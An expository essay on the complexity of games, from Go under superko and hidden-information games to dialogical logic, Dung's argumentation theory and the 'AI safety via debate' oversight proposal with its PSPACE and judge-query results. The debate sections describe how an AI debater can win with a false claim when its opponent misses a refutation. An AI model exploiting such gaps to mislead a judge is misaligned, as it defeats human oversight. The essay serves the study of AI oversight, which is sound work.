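Many versions of Go, including the Chinese rules, have a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The rule guarantees that the game ends, but it can make the winner harder to determine because the legal moves depend on the whole history of the game.

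Under superko, a capture may be legal if the players reached the current board by one route and illegal if they reached it by another, so the same board can have different winners. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports that the rule slowed an earlier Go-solving program by a factor of more than 1,000 on a 4×4 board. Filling your own eye is never useful under the basic ko rule, but it can be under superko, because any change to the board can make a later capture legal.

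A game without repetitions lasts at most exponentially many moves, so the recursive procedure can solve it with exponential memory. EXPSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with that much memory, contains EXPTIME and is strictly larger than PSPACE. Robson showed in 1984 that banning repetition makes chess and checkers EXPSPACE-complete. *A Note on Computational Complexity of Kill-all Go* (2019) describes a formula game that Robson introduced for this purpose, with a similar ban on repetition.

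Robson's method does not work for Go, and Demaine and Hearn explain one obstacle. If kos are the only things that change on the board, every change can be reversed. The positions then form an undirected graph, and superko forbids returning to a node, so the players are playing undirected Geography. Matchings solve that game in time polynomial in the size of the graph. The graph is exponentially large, so this takes exponential time, and the problem is therefore no harder than EXPTIME.

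In November 2026, Bläser and Czerner overcame this obstacle with local patterns that pass through four states in a fixed order. Black moves a pattern from A to B and from C to D, and White moves it from B to C and from D to A. The patterns never run backward, so the corresponding graph is directed. With n patterns, it has 4ⁿ nodes.

This graph is the same for every problem of a given size, so the formula has to be encoded in the history of the game. The input therefore includes a Boolean circuit that computes whether a given board has already occurred. Bläser and Czerner proved that Go under superko is EXPSPACE-complete when the history is given in this form. Their positions can also arise in legal play, which is doubtful for the positions in Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's chess proof. The question is still open if the input is only a board, or a board with a full list of earlier positions.

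### Hidden moves and random moves

Hiding a move can change who wins. In formula A, the exists-player wins by setting x to true and copying y. If the exists-player can't see y, copying is impossible, and the game becomes formula B, which the forall-player wins.

Now suppose neither player sees the other's choice of y or z. If x is true, the exists-player wins when y and z match, and the forall-player wins otherwise. Neither has a winning strategy, and the most either can guarantee is an even chance of winning, by choosing with a coin toss. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (2017) avoids this by letting only one of the two players lack information.

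Hidden information doesn't always raise a game's complexity class. If a single ∃-player never sees some of the ∀ variables, moving those variables to the end of the order gives an ordinary quantified formula of the same length. The problem gets harder when members of a team see different information, as in dependency quantified Boolean formulas, whose truth is NEXPTIME-complete to decide.

Hidden information also makes games harder to solve when play can be long. A player who can't see everything has to keep track of all the positions that are still possible, and 2ˢ positions form 2 to the power 2ˢ different sets. John Reif showed in 1984 that some such games are complete for doubly exponential time.

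A random opponent has a milder effect. In 1985 Christos Papadimitriou studied formulas in which coin tosses replace the forall-player, and asked whether the exists-player can win with probability above one half. To find the best probability, the recursive procedure averages the two results at each coin toss and takes the larger one at each ∃. It stores fractions instead of truth values, but they are short enough to fit in polynomial memory. Papadimitriou proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete, so replacing a clever opponent with a random one doesn't make it easier in general.

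It does change the results for individual formulas. The exists-player always wins formula A, and wins formula B half the time against a random y, even though formula B is false.

| Rules | Example | Complete for |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomially long, everything visible | Hex, chess with a draw rule | PSPACE |
| Polynomially long, random opponent | Papadimitriou's formulas | PSPACE |
| Polynomially long, teammates see different things | Dependency formulas | NEXPTIME |
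| Long, repetition allowed | Chess without a draw rule, Go with basic ko | EXPTIME |
| Long, repetition banned | Chess with a ban on repetition | EXPSPACE |
| Long, hidden information | Reif's games | Doubly exponential time |

### Choosing the rules of a dispute

The same rules matter for disputes. Suppose two people argue before a judge, and a board shows the claims each currently defends. If they can withdraw claims and restore them later, the claims behave like kos, and the dispute could in principle settle questions that require exponential time. But no judge could hear exponentially many turns. A polynomial limit on length keeps the dispute within PSPACE if the judge can evaluate the final board efficiently.

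A limit on the length of a dispute also requires a rule for deciding disputes that reach the limit unfinished. Some chess positions can be won only by playing more than fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, so the fifty-move rule turns them into draws. If an unfinished dispute counts as a win for the defender, a defender with a bad case can win by stalling.

Two kinds of ban on repetition have very different effects. Geography forbids using the same node twice, which keeps the game short. Similarly, a dispute with 200 possible arguments would end within 200 turns if no argument could be made twice. Superko forbids only returning to the same overall position. In a dispute with 200 claims that can each be on or off the board, a similar rule would allow up to 2²⁰⁰ positions before the dispute had to end. To enforce it, the judge would also need a complete record of past positions, or something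 like Bläser and Czerner's circuit.

Whether the record is open matters even in a short dispute. A side that can't see a document its opponent relies on may lose a case it could have won by answering it, just as the exists-player loses formula A when y is hidden. If both sides keep secrets, there may be no winning strategy for either, and the winner may simply have guessed well.

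## Deciding what winning an argument should establish

A game's rules also determine what a winning strategy shows. In Jaakko Hintikka's games, the players appeal to the facts, and a winning strategy shows that a sentence is true in a given situation. In Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz's dialogues, one player may rely only on what the other has granted, and a winning strategy shows that a claim is valid, meaning that its logical form alone guarantees it. In disputes based on Phan Minh Dung's theory, the players draw on a fixed stock of arguments, and a winning strategy shows that one of them can withstand the others.

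### Truth in a given situation

Hintikka's games have a verifier, who defends a sentence, and a falsifier, who attacks it. The situation settles whether each atomic statement, such as "this key opens that lock", is true. The players break the sentence down as follows:

- For "A or B", the verifier picks one of the two, and play continues with it. For "A and B", the falsifier picks.
- For "there is an x", the verifier picks an object. For "for every x", the falsifier picks.
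- For "not A", the players swap roles and continue with A.
- At an atomic statement the game ends. Whoever is then the verifier wins if the statement is true, and the other player wins if it is false.

Suppose a building has two locks and two keys, and each key opens only one lock. Ann claims that no key opens every lock, written as "not (there is a key that opens every lock)". She begins as the verifier, but the "not" makes Bob the verifier, so he has to name a key. Ann, now the falsifier, names the lock that his key doesn't open, and wins.

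The formula game is a special case of Hintikka's game in which the only objects are the values true and false. Play stops at the matrix, but it could continue: the forall-player would pick a clause and the exists-player would pick a literal from it, as they do at the end of the Geography construction.

In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski defined truth without games, by reducing the truth of a sentence step by step to the truth of atomic statements. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Logic and Games*, Wilfrid Hodges and Jouko Väänänen outline a proof that the player who starts as verifier has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is true by Tarski's definition.

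The equivalence also holds when there are infinitely many objects. Hodges (2010), in *Four paradigms for logical games*, gives the example

∀x ∃y ∀z (y > x ∧ y ≠ 2z),

which means that every natural number has a larger odd number. The falsifier picks x, the verifier picks y, and the falsifier picks z and one half of the "and". The verifier wins by always picking the next odd number. A play takes four moves and ends with a simple comparison of two numbers. For sentences about addition and multiplication in general, however, no algorithm can determine which player has a winning strategy. A judge may therefore be able to score every play correctly and still have no method for working out who should win.

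The equivalence between truth and winning depends on the players seeing each other's moves. If the verifier must match a 0 or 1 that the falsifier picked in secret, neither player has a winning strategy, as in formula A when y and z are hidden. In the logic that Hintikka and Gabriel Sandu built on such games, the corresponding sentence is neither true nor false.

With everything visible, the verifier can win "p or not p" in every situation by choosing p if it is true and "not p" if it is false. But this strategy may be impossible to use in practice. For example, if p is "P equals PSPACE", nobody knows which side is correct.

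### Validity and the opponent's concessions

In a Lorenzen dialogue, the proponent states a thesis and the opponent challenges it. The two then take turns challenging each other's statements or answering challenges, and a player who has no legal move loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) gives these rules for the logical words:

| Statement | Challenge | Answer |
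|---|---|---|
| A and B | ask for A or ask for B | state the half requested |
| A or B | ask which | state A or state B |
| if A then B | state A | state B |
| not A | state A | none |

Three further rules govern the dialogue as a whole:

- The proponent may state an atomic statement only if the opponent has already stated it.
- A player may answer only the latest challenge that is still unanswered.
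- At the start each player chooses a limit on how many times they may challenge the same statement, which keeps every play finite.

Take the thesis "if p and q, then p". The opponent challenges it by stating "p and q". The proponent can't state p yet, so the proponent challenges that statement by asking for its first half. The opponent has to state p. The proponent can now answer the original challenge with p, and the opponent has no move left. The proponent wins even though nobody has checked whether p is true.

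The proponent loses, however, when defending "p or not p". The opponent asks which, and the proponent has to choose "not p" because the opponent hasn't granted p. The opponent challenges "not p" by stating p. The proponent would now like to go back and answer the first question with p, but can answer only the latest unanswered challenge. That is the challenge to "not p", and a negation has no answer.

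These are the rules for intuitionistic logic, which grew out of L. E. J. Brouwer's view that mathematicians should assert "A or B" only if they can establish one of the two. The rules for classical logic let players return to earlier challenges and answer them again. The proponent can then win by changing the answer to p.

Intuitionistic rules do let the proponent win "not not (p or not p)". The opponent has to challenge it by stating "not (p or not p)", which the proponent can challenge by stating "p or not p". Play continues as before until the opponent has stated p. The proponent then challenges "not (p or not p)" a second time by restating "p or not p", and when the opponent asks which, the proponent answers p. This works only if the proponent has chosen a limit of at least two challenges.

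Lorenzen presented his first paper on these dialogues in 1958, but it was not until 1985 that Walter Felscher's *Dialogues, strategies, and intuitionistic provability* gave the first complete and correct proof that the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the thesis is intuitionistically valid. Sørensen and Urzyczyn's *Sequent Calculus, Dialogues, and Cut-Elimination* describes a close correspondence between the proponent's winning strategies and proofs in a standard formal system.

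Statman (1979), in *Intuitionistic propositional logic is polynomial-space complete*, proved that deciding whether a formula without quantifiers is intuitionistically valid is PSPACE-complete. Švejdar (2003), in *On the Polynomial-Space Completeness of Intuitionistic Propositional Logic*, gives a simpler proof of the result, which holds even for formulas whose only connective is implication. Classical validity is probably easier to decide, because a single assignment that makes a formula false is a short certificate that it is not valid. If every intuitionistically invalid formula also had a short certificate, NP would equal PSPACE. This difference in difficulty probably comes from the rule about which challenges a player may answer, even though that rule seems procedural.

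### Acceptability among competing arguments

Few everyday arguments are valid. Most give a reason that would normally be good enough but that a further fact could defeat. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed a theory of when such arguments are acceptable. It leaves out what the arguments mean and keeps only a graph of which ones attack which. Here is a chain of three:

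- A: The bridge is safe, because an engineer inspected it last month.
- B: The engineer had no licence, so the inspection doesn't count.
- C: The engineer did have a licence, but under a previous name.

Argument C attacks argument B, and B attacks argument A. Nothing attacks C, so we accept C and reject B. This removes the only objection to A, so we accept A too. In a dispute, the proponent puts forward A, the opponent replies with B, the proponent replies with C, and the opponent cannot reply.

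Someone might then discover that the licence under the previous name had expired. This new argument defeats C, so B stands again and A falls. A valid claim cannot be overturned this way, because a further concession by the opponent never takes away the proponent's winning strategy. The verdict on A also depends on which arguments people have thought of. If C is false but nobody has an objection to it, A remains acceptable.

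When arguments attack each other in a circle, there is more than one reasonable standard for accepting them. Suppose one witness says a getaway car was red (D) and another says it was blue (E), so D and E attack each other. Either would defeat a detective's hunch that the getaway car was the suspect's white car (F), and F is the only objection to the suspect's alibi (G).

The most cautious standard, called grounded, accepts the arguments that nothing attacks and rejects the arguments they attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. In this example, every argument has an attacker, so the grounded standard has no argument to start from and accepts nothing.

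The other two standards use sets of arguments that a person could hold together. A set is admissible if its members don't attack one another and it attacks every argument that attacks one of them. An admissible set is preferred if no larger admissible set contains it. Here the preferred sets are {D, G} and {E, G}. The alibi, G, belongs to both because F fails whichever witness is right.

| Standard | Accepts D? | Accepts G? | Difficulty in general |
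|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | no | no | polynomial time |
| In at least one preferred set | yes | yes | NP-complete |
| In every preferred set | no | yes | Π₂-complete |

An argument belongs to at least one preferred set if some admissible set contains it. A computer can check such a set quickly, but Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres proved in 1996 that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. An argument belongs to every preferred set if, for every admissible set without it, there is a larger admissible set containing that set. This condition has the "for every … there is" form of Π₂, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that deciding whether it holds is Π₂-complete.

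Dispute games can also decide acceptance. For the grounded standard, each reply must attack the previous argument, and the proponent may not repeat an argument, although the opponent may. If the disputed argument is grounded, the proponent can answer every attack with an argument that the procedure accepted at an earlier stage, and so never needs to repeat one. If it is not grounded, the opponent can attack it with an argument that no grounded argument attacks. The proponent's reply is then not grounded either, so the opponent can repeat this strategy until the proponent runs out of new arguments.

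In the game that tests whether an argument belongs to at least one preferred set, the proponent may repeat arguments but must not use two that conflict. The opponent may go back and attack any of the proponent's earlier arguments. Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in 2003 that in one version of this game, the opponent may need exponentially many rounds to show that an argument has no defence.

If neither player may repeat an argument that either has used, the dispute becomes Generalized Geography with the arrows reversed. Deciding who wins is then PSPACE-complete, and winning no longer shows that an argument is acceptable. Suppose B attacks A, C attacks B, and A attacks C. The proponent puts forward A, the opponent replies with B, and the proponent replies with C. The only reply to C is A, which the proponent has already used, so the opponent loses. But the proponent has relied on both A and C,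 which conflict, and none of the three standards accepts A.

### Hodges's objection

Hodges asks what the players in a logical game are trying to achieve. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, he and Väänänen call this the Dawkins question, after a similar question Richard Dawkins raised about games in evolutionary biology. Mathematicians can prove theorems about winning strategies without answering it, but a philosopher who wants to explain truth or proof by saying that a player is trying to win needs to describe an intelligible activity in which winning counts as success.

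Hintikka answered that the verifier is a person looking for something and the falsifier is a hostile Nature. Hodges and Väänänen object that Nature's motives are irrelevant and that nothing in the game corresponds to looking. In the game about odd numbers, for example, the verifier just names one. The equivalence with Tarski's definition still holds, but it doesn't show that the game explains truth, because deciding who has won already depends on which atomic statements are true.

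Hodges is harsher about Lorenzen's games, calling them "a paradigm example of obfuscation" in his 2010 slides. When the proponent claims "A and B", the opponent supposedly attacks by choosing one half, which saves the proponent from defending the other. When the proponent claims "if A then B", the opponent states A, which the proponent would have assumed anyway to prove B. According to Hodges, a play that the proponent wins is one part of a proof, and the opponent only selects the part. He can find no sensible motive for anyone to do this.

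A poor selection can also lead to the wrong result. Consider the thesis "p and (if p then p)", which is not valid. An opponent who asks for the first half wins at once, because the proponent can't state p. If the opponent instead asks for the second half, they have to state p to challenge it, and the proponent repeats p and wins.

Lorenzen claimed that his games justified both intuitionistic and classical logic. He and Lorenz regarded the intuitionistic rules as more basic, partly because they don't build in "p or not p". *On a game theoretic approach to a scientific language* argues that the principle behind this preference would equally support a different logic. To choose between sets of rules, people need a view of which claims ought to be winnable, and they can't get that view from the game.

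Hodges thinks some games of argument do have a purpose. Medieval students practised a kind of debate called *obligationes*, in which the respondent accepted a statement, usually a false one, and then had to answer questions without contradicting it. In Hodges's reconstruction of one, the opponent is plainly wearing a silly hat, but the respondent has accepted the statement that the opponent is not wearing one. Asked whether anyone is wearing a silly hat, the respondent says yes. Asked who, the respondent says "I don't know", and the arbiter approves, because naming the opponent would contradict the starting statement and naming anyone else would be false. The purpose was to train students to reason consistently, and winning had nothing to do with whether the starting statement was true.

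According to the abstract of his 2001 exchange with Erik Krabbe, Hodges concluded that games give logicians helpful metaphors and representations but no real analysis of logical concepts.

### Krabbe's reply

Krabbe, in *Dialogue Logic Restituted*, agrees that "attack" is the wrong word and prefers "challenge". But he says Lorenzen's rules make sense when someone criticises a position using only what its holder accepts.

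In his example, Abelard believes in an omnipotent God. Eloise tells him that if God is omnipotent, God can create a stone that God cannot lift. She doesn't have to believe this, because her aim is to show that Abelard can't reject it without giving up another of his beliefs. Eloise is therefore the proponent, and Abelard's beliefs are the opponent's concessions. She may use only atomic statements that he has granted, because she is holding him to his own views. If he asks about only one half of an "and", she can leave out the other half, since he evidently takes it for granted.

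The two players cooperate by agreeing to settle their disagreement in this way, and they compete because each wants a different outcome. Krabbe compares the opponent's helpful moves to moves in other competitive games, where even a player's least helpful move sometimes helps the other side. He also lets Abelard go back and challenge the half he passed over, so a full discussion can contain many lines of argument.

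This answers the Dawkins question, but it makes winning relative to what Abelard has conceded. Krabbe adapts a scale from Else Barth and Jo Martens and adds the fourth level himself:

1. Eloise wins one line of argument.
2. She wins every line that Abelard raises, until he can think of no more.
3. She has a winning strategy against anyone who grants what Abelard granted.
4. She has such a strategy, and her community generally accepts those concessions.
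5. She has a winning strategy whatever the opponent concedes.

Only the fifth level amounts to logical validity. With the thesis "p and (if p then p)", Eloise reaches the first level if Abelard asks for the second half, and the second level if he never thinks of asking for the first. A spectator who has only a transcript can't tell whether she had a winning strategy. Krabbe regards all five levels as legitimate kinds of success, but considers it a fallacy to claim a higher level than the speaker has achieved. Even at the third and fourth levels, Eloise's thesis may be false if one of the concessions is false.

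Hodges also complained that the players can't introduce anything new once a dialogue has started. Krabbe allows the proponent to put forward any sentence as a step towards the thesis. The opponent must then either challenge the sentence or grant it and ask how the thesis follows. This makes dialogues more realistic without changing which theses the proponent can always defend.

In Krabbe's model, the proponent argues and the opponent only asks for reasons. He notes that disputes are more complicated when both sides have a claim to defend. A debate between two AI systems that support different answers is a dispute of this more complicated kind.

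Other dialogical logicians have tried to bring evidence into the dialogue. Shahid Rahman and colleagues let players demand a reason for an atomic statement. For instance, a player who states that Bachir Diagne is from Senegal can offer a passport as evidence. Each kind of statement then needs its own rules about what counts as a reason, and winning establishes only what those rules can support.

### Proof as a dialogue with a sceptic

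Catarina Dutilh Novaes thinks Lorenzen's original framework is too adversarial. In her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dialogical logic summarises, a proof is a conversation between Prover and Skeptic. Skeptic grants the premises for the sake of argument, and Prover says what follows from them. Skeptic can ask why any step follows or look for a counterexample. Prover wants to convince Skeptic, who wants to be convinced only by steps that do follow. Skeptic's objections therefore help Prover produce a better proof, even though Skeptic is trying to find fault with it.

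Over time, she argues, mathematicians came to play both parts themselves. Someone writing a proof anticipates objections and answers them in advance, so Skeptic has become a "built-in opponent". Prover also has to establish both halves of an "and", so the result is a whole proof rather than the opponent-selected part that Hodges complained about.

Dutilh Novaes presents this as a rational reconstruction inspired by history, without claiming historical accuracy. It gives both players believable motives and helps explain why mathematicians write proofs in small, explicit steps. But her game takes its rules from existing proof systems, such as natural deduction, which formalises ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The dialogue can't by itself show that these rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Prover and Skeptic could agree on every step of an argument whose rules were unsound,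 so logicians have to prove soundness separately.

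## Writing a debate as a quantified formula

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) designed their debates for answers that a human supervisor can't check directly, because checking would take too long or require knowledge the supervisor lacks. They hoped that the winning strategy for both AI systems would be to tell the truth.

### The rules of the proposed game

1. Both debaters see the question.
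2. Each gives an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner.
5. Training rewards each debater for winning, and one debater's gain is the other's loss.

After training, a system can answer questions without holding a debate. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting.

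"AI safety via debate" gives the example of an American who asks where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater resigns because they have nothing to say that would change the judge's mind.

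Each statement in the debate has to answer the previous one, as each move does in Geography, so the debaters don't list everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. If Alice had responded to Bali by suggesting Hawaii, Bob should have won, because by giving up on Alaska she would have conceded that Bali was a good enough objection to it.

### Statements, speakers and the judge's rule

Take a yes-or-no question q, with Alice defending "yes" and Bob defending "no". The debate turns into a quantified formula as follows:

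- Each statement becomes a block of Boolean variables, because a computer stores text as bits. At 8 bits per character, a statement of up to 200 characters needs 1,600 variables.
- Alice's variables get the quantifier ∃ and Bob's get ∀, in the order in which they speak. Alice is therefore the exists-player and Bob the forall-player.
- The judge's rule becomes the matrix J, which is true when the judge would name Alice as the winner.

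With three statements each, the result is

∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ ∃a₃ ∀b₃ J(q, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃).

J must define a verdict for every possible transcript, including gibberish. One solution is to have the first debater who makes an illegal statement lose. If a debate ends early, blank statements can fill the remaining turns, like the dummy variables in earlier formulas. If J has to consist of clauses, extra ∃ variables at the end of the quantifier list can represent the steps of the judge's calculation. These variables don't correspond to anything a debater says.

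For an open question, the answers become the first two blocks. The holiday question is ∃a ∀b J(a, b), meaning that there is a destination a such that, for every alternative b, the judge doesn't prefer b to a. With 20 destinations, the judge compares one pair instead of working through the whole list. This works only if the judge's preferences are consistent. If the only options are Alaska, Bali and Hawaii, and the judge prefers Bali to Alaska, Hawaii to Bali and Alaska to Hawaii, then the formula is false and Bob can beat any answer.

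The formula assigns each debater a side, whereas the proposal by Irving and colleagues lets both debaters give the same answer, so that neither has to lie.

Irving and colleagues also want a single refutation to be enough to win. Teams in competitive debating lose credit for leaving an opponent's point unanswered, but in the proposed game Bob can ignore nine of Alice's ten points and win by refuting the tenth, as the forall-player wins by choosing one false clause. A judge who goes by overall impressions is using a different matrix. Some arguments combine many pieces of weak evidence, and refuting one piece shouldn't defeat the whole argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters handle these by stating their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack only the points where that confidence is too high.

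### Six statements with 20 options each

Suppose that each of the six statements has 20 options. Five bits are enough to number them, so the formula has 30 variables. The counts are:

| What we count | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible transcripts | 20⁶ = 64,000,000 |
| Lines of attack that Alice's strategy must answer | 20³ = 8,000 |
| Statements in Alice's strategy | 1 + 20 + 400 = 421 |
| Statements that the judge reads | 6 |

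Alice's strategy needs one opening statement, a reply to each of Bob's 20 possible first statements, and a reply to each of the 400 possible sequences of his first two statements. Bob then makes the last statement, which brings the number of lines of debate to 8,000. Bob's strategy needs more statements, 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420, because Alice speaks first.

*Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) describes a strategy as a part of the tree of all possible debates. Alice's part contains one branch wherever Alice speaks and every branch wherever Bob speaks, and Bob's part is the reverse. The two parts share exactly one path, the debate that takes place. The judge sees only this path.

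### How much one transcript shows

Alice's claim is true if she could have won against all 8,000 lines of attack. A transcript contains only one of them, so the correct verdict depends mostly on statements that nobody made. A debater can win with a false claim because the opponent missed a reply, as happens in some plays of formula B.

Irving and colleagues argue that one path is still evidence about the whole tree if strong debaters chose it. They compare the judge to an amateur who watches two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score, and the winner is probably the better player.

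How strongly a win supports a claim depends on how well the loser played. Suppose Alice's claim is false, so Bob has a winning strategy, but he finds a winning reply only 90% of the time at each of his three turns. If Alice exploits every mistake, she wins 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, of these debates. If half of all her claims are true and she always wins with those, about 79% of her winning claims are true. If Bob played perfectly, all of them would be true. If he never found a refutation, only half would be, and a win would give the judge no evidence about the claim.

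Players must make fewer mistakes in longer debates. If Bob had 50 turns instead of three, he would have to find a winning reply about 99.4% of the time to keep false claims to the same 27%.

### Defending either side

Negating a quantified formula swaps the two players' roles, so a debate can establish "no" as well as "yes". *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) includes both cases in its definition of a debate. One debater must be able to force the correct verdict whenever the answer is "yes", and the other whenever it is "no". Exchanging ∃ and ∀ and reversing the verdict turns one condition into the other.

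A single AI system that has to justify its answers lacks this symmetry. It can show that a contract has a loophole by quoting the loophole, but if there isn't one, the system may have nothing short to quote as evidence. In a debate, Alice can claim that the contract has no loophole and leave Bob to find one. If Bob is a strong debater and finds nothing, the judge has some reason to believe Alice.

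Swapping the order of speaking is different from swapping sides, and it can change the winner, as formulas A and B show. Irving and colleagues worry that speaking first could be a significant advantage or disadvantage in practice. Researchers could measure the effect and correct for it by holding each debate twice, once in each order, by having both debaters speak at once, or by borrowing a rule from Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points.

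### Why debates reach PSPACE and no further

Irving and colleagues summarise their theoretical result as "DEBATE = PSPACE". The result holds if the judge runs in polynomial time, the debaters make polynomially many statements of polynomial length, and both debaters play perfectly.

Debates can decide every problem in PSPACE because a polynomial-time reduction turns each instance into a quantified formula that the debaters can play as a game. They state values for the variables in order, and the judge evaluates the matrix. With perfect play, Alice wins exactly when the formula is true.

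The judge's rule has to suit the problem. The theorem guarantees that debate works with some polynomial-time judge for each problem in PSPACE, but not with every judge. Because TQBF is PSPACE-complete, a judge who can translate questions into formulas and evaluate a matrix is enough for every problem in PSPACE.

Debates of this kind can decide only problems in PSPACE, because a depth-first search can find the winner using polynomial memory. The search is the same recursive procedure used for formulas, with the judge's rule applied at the end of each line of debate. Its memory use stays polynomial because it works on one transcript at a time and the judge's rule runs in polynomial time.

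The search is slow. In the example with six statements, it may apply the judge's rule 64 million times, which takes about a minute if each application takes a microsecond. A person who spent ten minutes on each transcript would need more than 1,200 years without a break to do the same search, but could judge the actual debate in ten minutes.

In this model, one computer with polynomial memory could find any answer that debate reaches, given enough time. Debate moves the exponential work from the judge to the debaters. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the results to mean that the judge's limits need not restrict what debaters can establish.

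### Alternating machines

The mathematics is much older than the proposal and comes from *Alternation*, a 1981 paper by Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer on alternating machines. These machines have existential states, from which at least one possible next step must lead to "yes", and universal states, from which every possible next step must lead to "yes".

An alternating machine can simulate a debate. It chooses Alice's statements bit by bit in existential states and Bob's in universal states, then runs the judge's rule. Conversely, debaters can simulate any alternating machine. Alice chooses the next step from existential states and Bob from universal ones, and the judge replays the computation with their choices to check whether it accepts.

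The proof by Chandra and colleagues that alternating polynomial time equals PSPACE has two parts. First, an ordinary machine with memory t can use depth-first search to simulate an alternating machine that runs in time t. Second, an alternating machine can use the halving game to simulate, in time of order s², a nondeterministic machine with memory s.

Their machines could also have negating states, which reverse the answer, but they showed that these are unnecessary. The machine can keep two copies of its instructions, one with existential and universal states exchanged, and switch copies at each negation. This is the same trick as swapping the debaters' roles.

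*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of computationally unlimited provers who convince a polynomial-time verifier back to this work. Condon and colleagues had also studied debates between two powerful players before 2018. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to propose training AI systems with such a game.

Chandra and colleagues also describe alternation without players, as a process that splits into several offspring, each of which reports an answer for the parent to combine with "and" or "or". Irving and colleagues connect this kind of recursion with amplification, another proposal for supervising AI, in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for an AI system. Debate and amplification cover the same class of problems but can need different depths. Finding the best of 20 destinations takes a debate of two statements,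 while a recursion that compares them in pairs, like a knockout tournament, needs five levels.

### What extra rounds buy

With a fixed number of statements, debates correspond to the levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Irving and colleagues also match each level with a way of training AI systems:

| Statements | Formula | Class | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | J(q) | P | Supervised learning |
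| 1 | ∃a J(q, a) | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | ∃a ∀b J(q, a, b) | Σ₂ | Two-round game |
| n, fixed | ∃a₁ ∀b₁ … J | Σₙ | n-round game |
| Polynomially many | ∃a₁ ∀b₁ … J | PSPACE | Game with a variable number of rounds |

A supervised learning system learns from examples of correct answers, so the judge must be able to produce them. In reinforcement learning, the system proposes an answer and the judge only has to score it.

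A debate about a contract illustrates what each of the first three statements adds. Alice can establish that the contract has a loophole in one statement, by quoting the loophole. To establish that some amendment would remove every loophole, Alice proposes an amendment, and Bob tries in a second statement to find a loophole that survives it. In a third statement, Alice can cite a clause that closes the loophole Bob alleges. The judge then only has to check whether the clause does what Alice says, rather than search the contract for it.

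Some questions call for many rounds. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below some large number. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to split the claim between two halves of the range, Bob picks a half, and they repeat this until one number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | How Alice splits it | Bob's choice |
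|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 primes | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 primes | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 primes | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 prime | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up at each step and that 15 is not prime, so Bob wins. If Alice had given the correct total and split it correctly at each step, Bob would have had no wrong number to challenge.

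This debate takes 64 rounds for the numbers below 2⁶⁴, of which there are about 18 billion billion. Alice could finish in four rounds by splitting the range into 65,536 parts each time, but would then have to state a count for each part. To finish in one round, Alice would have to list a result for every number. With this method, the statements stay short if there is one round per binary digit, but grow exponentially with the number of digits if the number of rounds is fixed.

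### How much the judge has to read

A human judge's time is limited, so it matters whether the judge has to read the whole transcript. Condon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a voter who has time to hear only a few bits of a debate between two candidates. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which a judge who tosses some coins reads only a constant number of bits, however long the question is. If the candidate who says "yes" is right and plays well, the judge always decides correctly. If the candidate who says "no" is right and plays well, the judge has a limited chance of error, which repeating the check can reduce.

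In this format, the candidates write their statements in an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many bits. At the end, the "yes" candidate adds a proof that either an ordinary judge would have accepted the debate or the opponent broke the code's rules. A false proof contains so many errors that a small random sample will probably reveal one. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* shortened these debates to the size of the circuits that define the ordinary debate, up to logarithmic factors.

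Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied judges who don't toss coins. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to name the right winner. Their main technique is cross-examination:

1. The debaters finish an ordinary debate.
2. Alice writes out the judge's calculation, giving a value for every gate of a circuit that computes the judge's rule.
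3. Bob points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that the final value favours Bob.
4. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, the value Alice gave it and the values of its two inputs.

If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits. With a million gates, the judge would read 23 bits, whereas six statements of 200 characters contain 9,600. The transcript would be longer, however, because Alice has to write down a million extra bits. Cross-examination would hardly help in the version with 20 options, whose transcript has only 30 bits.

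A matching lower limit applies to any problem whose answer can depend on every bit of the question. If a judge reads k bits and chooses each one based on the previous ones, there are fewer than 2ᵏ places it could look. The judge must therefore read at least 20 bits to be able to reach any bit of a million-bit question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 bits are needed for a question of this length, regardless of the problem's complexity, but this ignores the size of the judge's circuit, and with a trillion gates their method takes 43 bits.

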